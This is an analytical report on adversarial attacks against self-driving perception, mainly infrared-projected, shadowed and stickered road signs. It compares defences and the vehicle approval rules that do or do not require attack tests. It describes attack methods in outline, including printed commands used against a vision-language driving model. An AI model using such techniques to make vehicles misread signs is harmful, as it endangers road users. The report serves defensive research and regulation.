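Here *w* stands for the network's weights, *x*ᵢ for a training image, *y*ᵢ for its correct label and *L* for the error. The inner part is an attack, which searches for the change *d* that increases the error most with the current weights. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. The new weights have different weak points, so the program alternates the two steps until training ends.

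The search for the worst change usually takes several small steps, each requiring another gradient calculation. With ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing as usual. The finished network runs as fast on the road as an ordinary one.

Adversarial training was one of two defences tested by Athalye and colleagues that did not rely on hidden gradients. A network trained this way still classified 47 per cent of small photographs correctly when each pixel value could change by about 8 levels out of 255, and the attacks did not disprove the claims of the method's designers. Accuracy with four of the other defences fell to zero under attack. According to *Robust Alignment* (2026), adversarial training is still widely recognised as the most effective practical method.

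Adversarial training protects less well against changes it did not include. In a 2025 study, MohajerAnsari and colleagues adversarially trained two sign classifiers and tested them on artificial shadows, which the training had not included. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on German signs.

| Network | Training | Unaltered signs | Shadowed signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 classifier | Ordinary | 95% | 56% |
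| YOLOv5 classifier | Adversarial | 74% | 69% |
| ViT-small | Ordinary | 96% | 23% |
| ViT-small | Adversarial | 68% | 60% |

After adversarial training, the YOLOv5 classifier gained 13 points of accuracy on shadowed signs and lost 21 on unaltered ones. It would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 60 per cent of the signs on the road carried such shadows. For ViT-small, the threshold is about 43 per cent. Attacks are surely much rarer than that, so on these figures adversarial training would make a sign reader less safe in everyday traffic.

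In the infrared tests by Zimmer and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered signs by only 0.1 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded 63 per cent of the time, even though its patterns were designed for the undefended network. Zhang likewise found that adversarial training of traffic forecasting models helped far more against attacks like those used in training than against a new one.

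### Training with descriptions of signs

The same 2025 study tested vision-language models as sign readers. Without adversarial training, the best of them, NVILA, fell from 99 per cent accuracy on unaltered signs to 86 per cent on shadowed ones. However, the study used existing attacks developed for conventional networks. An attacker who targets a vision-language model can try other methods, such as the printed commands that Burbano and colleagues used against DriveLM.

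These models also need powerful hardware. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for a car's perception system. NVILA took 80 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor and occupied 15 gigabytes of storage. The older LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels almost 12 metres. The researchers tried to shrink LLaVA-7B by storing its weights with fewer digits, but this made it slower.

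The study published in August 2026 avoids this delay by using language only during training, in a form of distillation, where a small network learns from a large one. NVILA writes a one-sentence description of each sign, with details such as its shape, colours and number, and another network turns the descriptions into lists of numbers. The small sign classifier learns both to name the sign and to produce image features that match the description of the correct sign. It also learns which sign names are similar in meaning. The designers then remove the language parts, leaving an ordinary classifier with no extra delay.

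The researchers trained four network designs this way and tested them against shadows, patches of light and printed patches. Accuracy under attack rose by 1 to 13 percentage points in every case. For example, one network improved from 61 to 74 per cent on shadowed German signs. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, accuracy on shadowed signs fell below the level achieved with ordinary training, which suggests that the content of the descriptions matters.

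The reported gains bring all four networks to 99.99 per cent accuracy on unaltered German signs, or about one mistake in 10,000 pictures. The eight designs that Pavlitska and colleagues trained on the same dataset reached 96.1 to 99.4 per cent. Such a large improvement needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

In a physical test, the researchers attached printed patches to a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances. The four networks gave 6 correct answers out of 16 with ordinary training and 12 with the new training. These answers come from only four photographs of one sign. The farthest was taken from 4.6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second.

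No attack in the study was adaptive. The researchers designed the digital attacks against LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN and tested whether they transferred to the new networks. They left testing against attackers with direct access to the defended network for future work, and they did not compare their method with adversarial training. The results show that the new networks better resist transferred attacks, which are relevant to an attacker at the roadside, but not how well they would resist an attacker with a copy of the network.

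### Comparison over time

A real stop sign remains a stop sign as the car approaches, and its image grows at a rate that matches the car's speed. Software can compare successive frames and raise an alarm if the predicted label changes or the bounding box jumps. This works best against attacks that succeed in only some frames, but it adds a short delay. If the software waits half a second to collect enough frames, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

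Zimmer and colleagues argue that such checks would do little against their infrared lamp. In one recording from a moving car, the network gave the same wrong answer for 162 of 163 frames, so the false sign was as consistent as a real one. They did not run the published checks, partly because they did not have the code. Their argument is convincing for that recording, but some of their other attacks worked in only about 80 per cent of frames, and a check might detect those gaps.

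The detector by Sahu and colleagues, which also compares successive frames, is fast enough for driving, taking 0.16 milliseconds per case on a workstation graphics card. However, its perfect score is little evidence that it would detect attacks other than the three it was trained on. An existing method that looks for unusual images without being trained on attacks could distinguish blurred images from ordinary ones, but not images altered by the other two attacks.

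Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attacker would need extremely precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals, which background noise would disturb. That is plausible for two of the attacks, but in the third the attacker adds ghost objects directly to the image data and controls every pixel.

Sahu and colleagues suggest that when the alarm goes off, the car should switch to a simpler controller that brings it to a safe stop. This could prevent a crash, but an attacker who only wants to leave the car stuck in the road could set off the alarm on purpose.

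### Adding lidar or radar

A second type of sensor helps only if the system combines the two sensibly. Suppose an attack makes the camera wrong 90 per cent of the time, while an undisturbed lidar misses 5 per cent of real cars and reports a false one 1 per cent of the time. If the two sensors fail independently, the outcome depends on the rule for combining them:

| Rule | Real car missed under a hiding attack | False car reported under an appearing attack |
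|---|---|---|
| Report a car if either sensor detects it | 4.5% | 90.1% |
| Report a car only if both detect it | 90.5% | 0.9% |

Neither rule protects against both attacks. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian behaved as if it followed the "either" rule.

The sensors may also fail together. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Yulong Cao and colleagues attacked camera-lidar fusion by shaping a solid object so that the system failed to detect it with either sensor. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the pattern of returning laser pulses, so one change can disturb both. In that case, the low figure of 4.5 per cent no longer applies.

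Later simulations showed that an attacker may not need to disturb the lidar. Sahu and colleagues tested two end-to-end driving networks that combine cameras with lidar, and altered only the camera images. When they blurred every frame, both networks failed almost completely, even though the lidar data remained accurate. The networks had probably learned to rely on the cameras for much of the driving task.

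Lidar and radar are least useful against attacks on signs. They can detect a metal plate beside the road, but they can't distinguish a printed 50 from an 80. Adding either sensor can therefore reduce the danger of hitting a vehicle while doing almost nothing against sign attacks.

### Checking against a map

A stored map can supply the speed limit or the position of a stop sign without using the camera. If the map lists 50 km/h and the camera reports 80, a car that always takes the lower value stays at 50, so an attack that raises the limit fails. The same rule makes the car obey a false limit of 20 on an 80 km/h road. Ignoring the sign would also be dangerous, because the system cannot distinguish it from a genuine temporary limit at roadworks.

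Zimmer and colleagues point out that map data is often missing or outdated for new roads, construction zones and indoor sites. Their view that a map would not stop their attack is based on how they expect cars to behave rather than on a test. The best evidence for this kind of check comes from simulations by Wong and colleagues, in which comparing the network's direction with a planned GPS route kept a car in its lane. However, those simulations covered steering, not signs.

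### Protection tested in a driving system

The tests of smoothing, adversarial training, distillation and the two attack detectors counted correct answers on images, so they do not show whether a car with these defences would have fewer collisions. System-level evidence comes mostly from simulators and mainly covers simpler protections, such as emergency braking, driver intervention and fixed driving rules.

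Chen and colleagues ran OpenPilot in a simulator at 80 km/h behind slower vehicles. They fed the software a false distance to the vehicle ahead, a false curve in the lane, or both, instead of simulating the attacker's patches. The errors were as large as those that earlier attacks had caused. Without protection, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each protection prevented, with 120 planned runs for each type of error.

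| Protection | False distance | False lane | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Emergency braking that uses the attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, command limits and independent braking | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

An independent sensor made a large difference when the distance was false. The simulation assumed that the attacker could not disturb this sensor, so the 100 per cent result is a best case. Independent braking performed much worse in Zhou and colleagues' simulation, which used a higher speed and a different attack.

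Emergency braking was less useful against a false lane. It prevented some accidents only because the car was also accelerating towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes before the car left its lane.

When both values were false, the driver alone prevented 69 per cent of accidents, but the driver and automatic protections together prevented 52 per cent. Chen and colleagues had given emergency braking priority over the driver, so it could override a driver who was steering back into the lane. Against a false lane, an alert simulated driver who reacted within 1 second prevented 77.5 per cent of accidents, compared with 40 per cent for one who took 3.5 seconds.

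## What safety standards and vehicle approval rules require

In Europe and many countries elsewhere, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model, which requires showing that it manages the risks from broken parts, from hackers and, for automated driving, from sensors that perform badly. It is unclear which rules apply to an attacker who shines invisible light on a road sign, because the attacker doesn't break a part or get into a computer. Under UN Regulation 155, the main rule on vehicle cyber security, a carmaker must test for such an attack only if the carmaker or the authority checking its work treats the attack as a relevant risk.

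### One altered sign under five documents

Someone could project infrared light onto a 50 km/h sign so that a car whose camera has no infrared filter reads the limit as 80. Zimmer and colleagues produced this kind of error in their tests. Five documents each cover a different part of preventing such errors. Regulation 155 is law, while the other four come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and carmakers use them voluntarily as evidence of good practice.

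*ISO 26262* covers functional safety, meaning protection against faults. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which sets approval rules for driverless vehicles, defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risks from "malfunctioning behaviour". In this case the lens, the sensor and the processor all work, so an engineer looking for faults would probably find none. It could be argued that the misreading is still a malfunction, because the same regulation counts "unintended behaviour" of a component as one, and nobody intended the car to read 80. But the camera picked up infrared light, as its designers intended when they left out the filter.

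*ISO 21448* covers systems that perform badly although nothing is broken. The EU regulation has a similar category, operational safety, which includes false and missed detections and disturbances such as fog, shadows and sunlight. The misread sign has the same effect as these. However, ISO 21448 excludes cyber security threats. The EU definition covers human behaviour only as foreseeable "misuse/errors" by the vehicle's occupants and other road users, which poorly describes a stranger using a lamp to make the system misread a sign.

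*ISO/SAE 21434* covers cyber security engineering, and its users expect deliberate attackers. Regulation 155 has much the same content, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority. Both start from the vehicle's electronics, which the attacker considered here never touches.

ISO published *ISO/PAS 8800* (*Road vehicles*) in December 2024. It covers AI elements in series-production vehicles, including trained models, and addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour due to "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors. A wrong speed limit is an insufficient output whatever caused it, so this document fits the case best. It describes properties that a carmaker can use to argue that its AI is safe, but does not go into the details of deep neural networks. ISO already lists it for revision.

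Each team of engineers can therefore have a sound reason for leaving the case to another. Suppose the safety team checks recordings of a million drives past signs and finds none lit by infrared. If *p* is the chance of meeting such a sign on one drive, then

$$(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000} \ge 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \le \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

with 95 per cent confidence. The team can reasonably call that negligible, although the figure describes roads on which nobody was attacking signs. The security team works through the official list of threats, finds no altered signs on it and moves on. Both teams have done careful work, and the car still reads 80.

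This gap is wider for imperceptible attacks than for inconspicuous ones. Trees cast shadows on signs every day, so a team that follows ISO 21448 already has to consider shadows, and any improvement also helps against an attacker who paints a false shadow. Few natural events project a pattern of infrared light onto a sign, so ordinary safety work is unlikely to find the problem.

### How Regulation 155 works

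The rule comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle regulations also apply in many countries outside Europe. In the EU, the rule has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a carmaker to first obtain a certificate for its cyber security management system, the company processes for finding and treating risks. This certificate lasts at most three years and is unrelated to a robustness certificate for a neural network. For each vehicle type, the carmaker must then assess the risks, add proportionate protections and test whether they work. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, alone or together with the carmaker. It cannot test everything, so it samples, mainly from the risks that the carmaker rated as high. If the carmaker rates camera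 deception as a low risk, the authority is therefore less likely to test for it.

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every carmaker must consider. Four entries come close to the altered sign.

| Entry | Threat | Protection listed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | False messages, for example from other vehicles or navigation satellites | Check that messages are authentic |
| 6.1 | Information from an unreliable or untrusted source | Check that messages are authentic |
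| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| 32.1 | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

None of these protections would stop the lamp. A road sign has no digital signature for the car to check, and the attacker needs no access to the car. Entry 32.1 is the closest to this attack, because its example is a magnet that falsifies the readings of a gearbox sensor. But the part of the annex that assigns protections to threats describes this entry only as unauthorised hardware.

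More usefully, UNECE suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensor data, although this suggestion unexpectedly appears next to the entries on falsified mileage and speed records. A stored map could be the second source for a speed limit, with the difficulties at roadworks described earlier.

The list is a minimum. Carmakers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and where a listed protection does not suit the risk, they must find one that does. The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete or the testing insufficient. A strict authority could therefore already ask a carmaker how its camera responds to infrared light.

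The carmaker might reply that this is not a cyber security issue. UNECE defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components" but does not define a cyber threat. A lamp pointed at a metal sign is not a typical one. However, the regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, and the magnet example shows that its drafters had physical tricks in mind. The authority has the better argument when light enters the camera directly. Its case is weaker for a sticker on a sign, because the attacker does nothing to the car.

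Authorities could settle the question without rewriting the regulation. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must tell the other authorities what methods it uses and what minimum performance it expects, and they have 14 days to comment. If they cannot agree, a UNECE working party decides on a common interpretation, which all authorities must then follow. A single authority could start this process by including deceived sensors in its criteria.

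### The new rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related rules for vehicles that do the whole driving task. UN Regulation 185 provides for type approval, while Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries without it, such as the United States.

Carmakers must set up an audited safety management system, with company processes covering the driving system from design to retirement. They must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. They record the evidence in a safety case.

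The rules contain few fixed tests. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them said they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". His remarks appear in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

In comments to the US government, a car industry association and a consumer organisation both criticised the draft's lack of measurable criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that nobody can yet measure whether a system drives as well as "a competent and careful human driver". It also argued that rules about company processes do not guarantee any minimum level of safety. Consumer Reports (2026) asked for objective criteria and warned that without independent review a safety case could become a "documentation exercise".

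Fixed tests are particularly weak against deliberate attacks. If the rules listed twenty altered signs, carmakers would train their networks on those twenty, and an attacker would use a different one. The broken defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined also show that each defence must be tested with an attack designed for it. A safety case can include or omit such tests, and only a reviewer who knows the attack research is likely to notice if they are missing. The independent review that Consumer Reports demands therefore matters more for attacks than for braking distances, which any competent test track can measure.

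The draft also contained absolute requirements. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, one clause stated that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", and another required it to obey traffic rules. Taken literally, these clauses cover attacks without mentioning them, because a car driving at 80 in a 50 zone breaks the traffic rules whatever its camera recorded. The Alliance wants the United States to replace such clauses with a ban on unreasonable risk, because sensors can be blocked and other road users are unpredictable. That would be fairer to carmakers, but they could then argue that attacks are too rare to be an unreasonable risk.

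Regulation 185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent member countries the text with a notice dated 30 July. The regulation takes effect six months after the notice, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object before then. UN News had reported after the vote that it would take effect in roughly a month, which does not match the formal notice.

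NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a successful vote establishes the global regulation immediately, but each country then has to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot do so has to explain why in writing.

### Guidance and unfinished work

A guidance document will explain how to apply both regulations. It could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The May draft covers the credibility of simulations, the structure of a safety case and incident reporting, and it creates no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Even a detailed chapter on attacks would therefore only help carmakers and authorities interpret their existing duties.

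A second phase of work, on the regulations themselves, is due to produce proposals by January 2029. Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end networks need their own requirements, according to a summary of papers for October 2026 meetings (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It pointed out that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a network's decision or find its cause. That would also make an attack harder to recognise than in a modular system, which at least keeps a list of the objects and signs it detected.

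The Netherlands proposed an AI management system at another meeting that month. Under this system, carmakers would control their training data, model development and validation through audited processes, and authorities would not need special test procedures for AI or a new approval for each updated model. This would let a carmaker retrain a network quickly after someone publishes an attack. The carmaker would also decide how thoroughly to test the retrained network, which may have lost accuracy on ordinary signs, as several adversarially trained networks did.

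Another paper on AI in vehicle safety is stricter about retraining. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the paper, a retrained system is a new version and must be validated and assessed again before a controlled software update.

### European Union rules

The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They cover vehicles that operate within a set area, travel between fixed points or park themselves. A 2026 European Commission amendment removed the reference to predefined parking facilities from the definition of automated parking. Parking deserves attention in tests for infrared attacks because car parks are often dim.

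Under the 2022 regulation, manufacturers must describe the vehicle's sensors and maps and explain which ordinary, critical and failure scenarios they tested. The European Commission counts rare conditions, such as low sun dazzling a camera, as critical scenarios. A manufacturer could add an altered sign to these scenarios and report the results.

Whether it needs to do so depends partly on how one reads "unreasonable risk", which is defined as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Suppose human drivers crash once per million kilometres and a driverless car once per two million. If only the overall rate matters, attacks could double the car's crash rate before it became worse than a human driver. If each situation counts separately, a car that misreads an infrared-lit sign fails, because a human driver would read that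 sign correctly. The definition mentions both the overall level and comparable situations, so it supports either reading.

Most of the production cars that researchers have fooled had driver assistance but were not driverless. UNECE has a separate regulation for driver assistance, in force since September 2024. Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE* (2025) notes that the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle. This is reasonable when the driver can see the error, but if a car adjusts its speed to the signs it reads, a driver who missed the real sign has little reason to doubt a displayed limit of 80.

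Since July 2024, new cars in the EU have also needed intelligent speed assistance, which warns or gently slows a driver who exceeds the speed limit. Many of these systems read signs with a camera. Their approval tests use genuine signs, so they do not show how the system responds to an attack. If the system reads 80 on a 50 km/h road, it does not warn a driver doing 70. The driver can override the system if it reads a limit that is too low.

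The EU's AI Act is the clearest about attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and it names adversarial examples and training data poisoning. But Article 2 exempts products under the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act, including this duty. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Article 15 can therefore influence future approval rules, but an authority cannot use it to reject a car today.

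The Act treats roadside equipment differently from vehicles. It lists AI safety components in the management and operation of road traffic as high-risk. A network that detects wrong-way drivers and triggers warnings could well qualify. A forecast used only for route guidance probably does not, because its failure would mainly delay people. EU law may thus require protection against adversarial examples for roadside cameras before it does so for cameras in cars.

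These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### The United States and China

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and there is no type approval. NHTSA steps in mainly after sale, by investigating defects. The law requires the standards to be objective and measurable, which makes it hard to write a general requirement that vehicles resist attacks. A standard could specify a particular altered sign, but passing that test would not show that a vehicle resists other alterations.

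NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will accept comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters, including safety cases, testing methods, work zones and data reporting. None of them is about cyber security, though the chapter on testing could cover attacks. For now, a US carmaker does not have to show anyone the results of attack tests before selling a car. If an attack later revealed an unreasonable risk, NHTSA could treat the weakness as a defect.

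In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59 per cent of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect things as well as human drivers do. Such a test would help with ordinary mistakes, but a car with an unfiltered camera could pass it and still be vulnerable to the infrared attack unless the test included light that people cannot see.

China published a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 vehicles, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative at UNECE said the country had based its rules on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions. For example, a level 3 car must try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic if the driver fails to take over. This would also limit the disruption from an attack meant only to leave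 cars stuck in the road, provided the car can still find the roadside.

### Records and reports after an incident

Regulation 155 requires vehicles to log data that help detect attacks and analyse them afterwards. At least once a year, the carmaker must report its monitoring results to the authority, including any new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work. To meet these duties, someone must be able to recognise an attack in the data, which usually requires the camera images.

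A May 2026 proposal for the global regulation on automated driving would require images to be recorded from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The UNECE working party adopted a revised version that month, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

A seven-second recording is long enough to capture some attacks. At 50 km/h a car covers 97 metres in that time, so if it ran a stop sign and hit something in the junction, the recording would show the approach to the sign. It would not show a false speed limit sign that the car passed half a minute before the crash. Saving a short clip each time the car accepts a new speed limit would capture such signs, but it would also mean storing more pictures of public streets.

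Image quality also affects whether an investigator can detect an attack. An investigator could notice the coloured patch left by an infrared pattern, but a faint digital perturbation might disappear when the car compresses the picture for storage. If the attacker altered the data after the point where the car records it, the stored picture would look normal.

The draft guidance also covers the reporting of cyber security problems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with any identified cyber security threat to such a unit. An ECU (electronic control unit) is one of the car's computers. Under the new wording, a carmaker would have to report a threat even if no attacker had broken in. The wording still refers to a threat to a computer, so a carmaker could argue that a lamp shining on a sign does not qualify.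 The same proposal deletes "ADS control channel manipulated" from the examples.

In the United States, a 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or level 2 assistance. Consumer Reports wants these reports to state whether the system failed, whether it asked a person to take over and whether it was operating outside its intended conditions. After an infrared attack, a company could truthfully answer no to all three. A more revealing question would be whether the system's record of signs and objects matched the scene. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report the distance driven with the system on, since the number of crashes alone is a poor measure of safety. With that figure, investigators could at least notice an unusual cluster of unexplained errors on one stretch of road.

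### Which rules require attack tests

A rule can require attack tests, accept their results as evidence, or not address such tests. The table applies these three categories to perception tests.

| Rule or standard | Position on attack tests of perception |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Required if the risk assessment identifies the attack as a risk needing protection |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Similar to Regulation 155, but voluntary |
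| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Usable as evidence in the safety case |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Usable as evidence when the manufacturer includes attacks in its scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Usable as evidence; voluntary |
| ISO 21448 | Usable where the same error can also occur by accident; voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Protection against adversarial examples required for some traffic-management systems, but not directly for cars |
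| ISO 26262 | Silent |
| EU tests for intelligent speed assistance | Silent |
| US federal safety standards | Silent |

Article 15 does not prescribe a particular test, but a supplier could hardly show that its system resists adversarial examples without testing it against some. For cars, Regulation 155 gives authorities the most power, because they can refuse approval under it. Since the carmaker writes the risk assessment, an authority that wants to see attack tests has to check which threats the assessment leaves out.

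## Using attack findings in the testing and approval of perception systems

An approval authority can ask for attack tests under Regulation 155, and a carmaker can put the results in a safety case. But engineers could spend the same time on fog, worn signs and ordinary mistakes. Whether attack tests are worth that time depends on how plausible the attacks are and whether the results also make cars safer when nobody is attacking.

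### Why not knock over the sign?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that an attacker who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of neural networks and works in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle sticker takes expertise to design and may not fool the network in the car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway.

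The same researchers looked for a real system whose attacker would need an altered input that people cannot distinguish from the original, and found none. They accepted that subtlety can help an attacker deny the attack or continue it for longer. In one case they rejected, a driver could alter a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. A person may then review the photograph, however, and obscuring the plate would defeat the reviewer as well as the camera.

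The objection is convincing if the attacker wants to cause a crash at a junction and does not care which car is involved, but weaker if the attacker has a particular target. Every driver notices a missing sign, whereas an infrared lamp affects only cars whose cameras lack an infrared filter, and the attacker can switch it off before anyone investigates. Nobody knows how many people would choose the lamp for these advantages.

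Attack research is also useful when no attack is expected, because it shows what a network relies on. Wicker and colleagues tested a traffic-light classifier that had won a public competition with an accuracy above 90 per cent. They found a weakness that the accuracy score had not revealed. Their search changed the classifier's answer by altering, on average, fewer than 5 of the 37,632 values in a picture. They then altered 500 pictures that it had not labelled green, and it labelled all of them green. For some pictures, changing a single pixel was enough.

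A defence can do more harm than good if it causes extra mistakes on ordinary signs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which one defended network was worth using only if at least 7.1 per cent of inputs were attacks. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others about how to count errors, arguing that a rare error can matter a great deal if attackers can find it easily, repeat it and use it against many networks. His argument applies well to cars, since thousands may run the same network.

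### Whether resisting attacks helps in bad weather

If training against attacks also helped with fog, worn paint and glare, carmakers would have a reason to do it even if no attacker ever appeared. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, gave a mathematical reason to expect some benefit. Suppose a linear classifier misreads a share *m* of the copies of a picture after someone adds random noise of standard deviation σ. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is then

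$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(m).$$

The formula for randomised smoothing can be used in reverse to calculate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate under noise. If a classifier misreads 1 per cent of pictures with noise of σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In a 32 by 32 colour picture, this noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy picture.

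Ford and colleagues found that real networks approximately followed this relationship. They also found that adversarial training, which moves the nearest errors further away, improved accuracy on noisy and blurred pictures but reduced it on pictures with fog or low contrast. With the strongest reduction in contrast, accuracy was 85.7 per cent for the ordinary network and 55.3 per cent for the adversarially trained one. Real fog also lowers contrast, so a sign reader trained this way could perform worse in fog, when drivers most need help.

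The noise, blur and fog in those tests were digital effects. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers on unedited photographs that differed from the training pictures. More accurate networks usually do better on any set of photographs, so the researchers predicted each network's score from its ordinary accuracy. They call the difference between the actual and the predicted score *effective robustness*. If networks with 80 per cent ordinary accuracy usually score 68 per cent on the new photographs, one that scores 70 per cent has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

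On a newly collected version of the standard test set, effective robustness was practically uncorrelated with robustness to attacks (−0.05). Its correlation with robustness to artificial noise, blur and weather was 0.24. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped on several sets of natural photographs, but it did not always work.

Neighbouring video frames were a partial exception. They look almost identical to people, but a network can label them differently. A car's camera records similar footage. On one video collection, adversarially trained networks scored 6.7 points better on the worst frames than expected from their ordinary accuracy. But their ordinary accuracy was low, and among networks of one common design, those with adversarial training were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than those without it.

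*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of road signs and trained a separate model to produce realistic snow and rain. Networks trained on that model's pictures performed better than adversarially trained ones. Searching for the weather that caused the most errors produced the most robust network, but random weather worked about as well and took less computing. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a similar method helped more as conditions got harder, but helped only modestly with rain.

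Searching for the worst case can help with weather if the search covers weather conditions. Resistance to tiny pixel changes is a poor substitute for such a search, although *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) offers some evidence to the contrary. It describes a driving network that, after training against attacks, also made smaller errors under artificial snow, frost, noise, spatter and changed contrast. The result does not settle how the network would drive in real snow.

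Sign wear is the clearest case in which one test can cover both attacks and ordinary conditions. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) describes sign damage designed to fool a classifier while looking natural. Photographs of a printed 50 speed limit sign with such damage did fool one. Adversarial training and image cleaning helped but left room for improvement. A network that misreads a realistically worn sign needs fixing whether or not the damage was deliberate. The same applies to a network that fails in the glare of flashing emergency lights.

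A carmaker that has trained a network against attacks still has to test it separately in fog, rain and low sun.

### What a run of clean tests proves

The rule behind the earlier estimate for infrared-lit signs, at most 3 in a million drives, works for any number of tests. If a car passes *n* signs without a failure, under fixed conditions and with each pass independent, the highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

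$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The shortcut works well for *n* above about 30. With 300 clean runs, the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs in total to support the same limit. The tester has to choose that plan before starting, because adding runs until the result looks good enough would invalidate the confidence figure.

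Whether a 1 per cent error rate is acceptable depends on how often the condition occurs. At that rate, a car that passes ten speed limit signs a day would misread about one every ten days. This is too often for ordinary signs, so they require far larger tests on recorded drives, but the same rate may be acceptable for a rare kind of damage.

Test trials can easily fail to be independent. Three hundred video frames from one approach share the same sign, light and camera angle, so they are closer to one trial than to 300. Repeated drives past the same sign are not independent either. In the production-car tests by Wang and colleagues, each altered sign fooled a given car either every time or never. If a tester drives past ten altered signs 30 times each without a failure, the 300 runs are strong evidence about those ten signs. For other signs of the same kind, they count as only ten trials,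 and up to 26 per cent of such signs could still fool the car.

The calculation fails altogether against someone who searches for failures. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible sticker designs fools the car. A tester who tries 300 random designs has a 74 per cent chance of finding none that work. An attacker who tries 3,000 designs on a similar car has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and can then use that design every time. If *F*(*a*) is the failure rate with design *a*, random tests estimate the average of *F*, while the attacker looks for its maximum:

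$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(a_i) \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \max_a F(a).$$

Lowering a network's average error does not necessarily lower its worst-case error. Gilmer and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which a network failed on fewer than one in 100 million random test inputs, yet an attacker could still reliably find errors.

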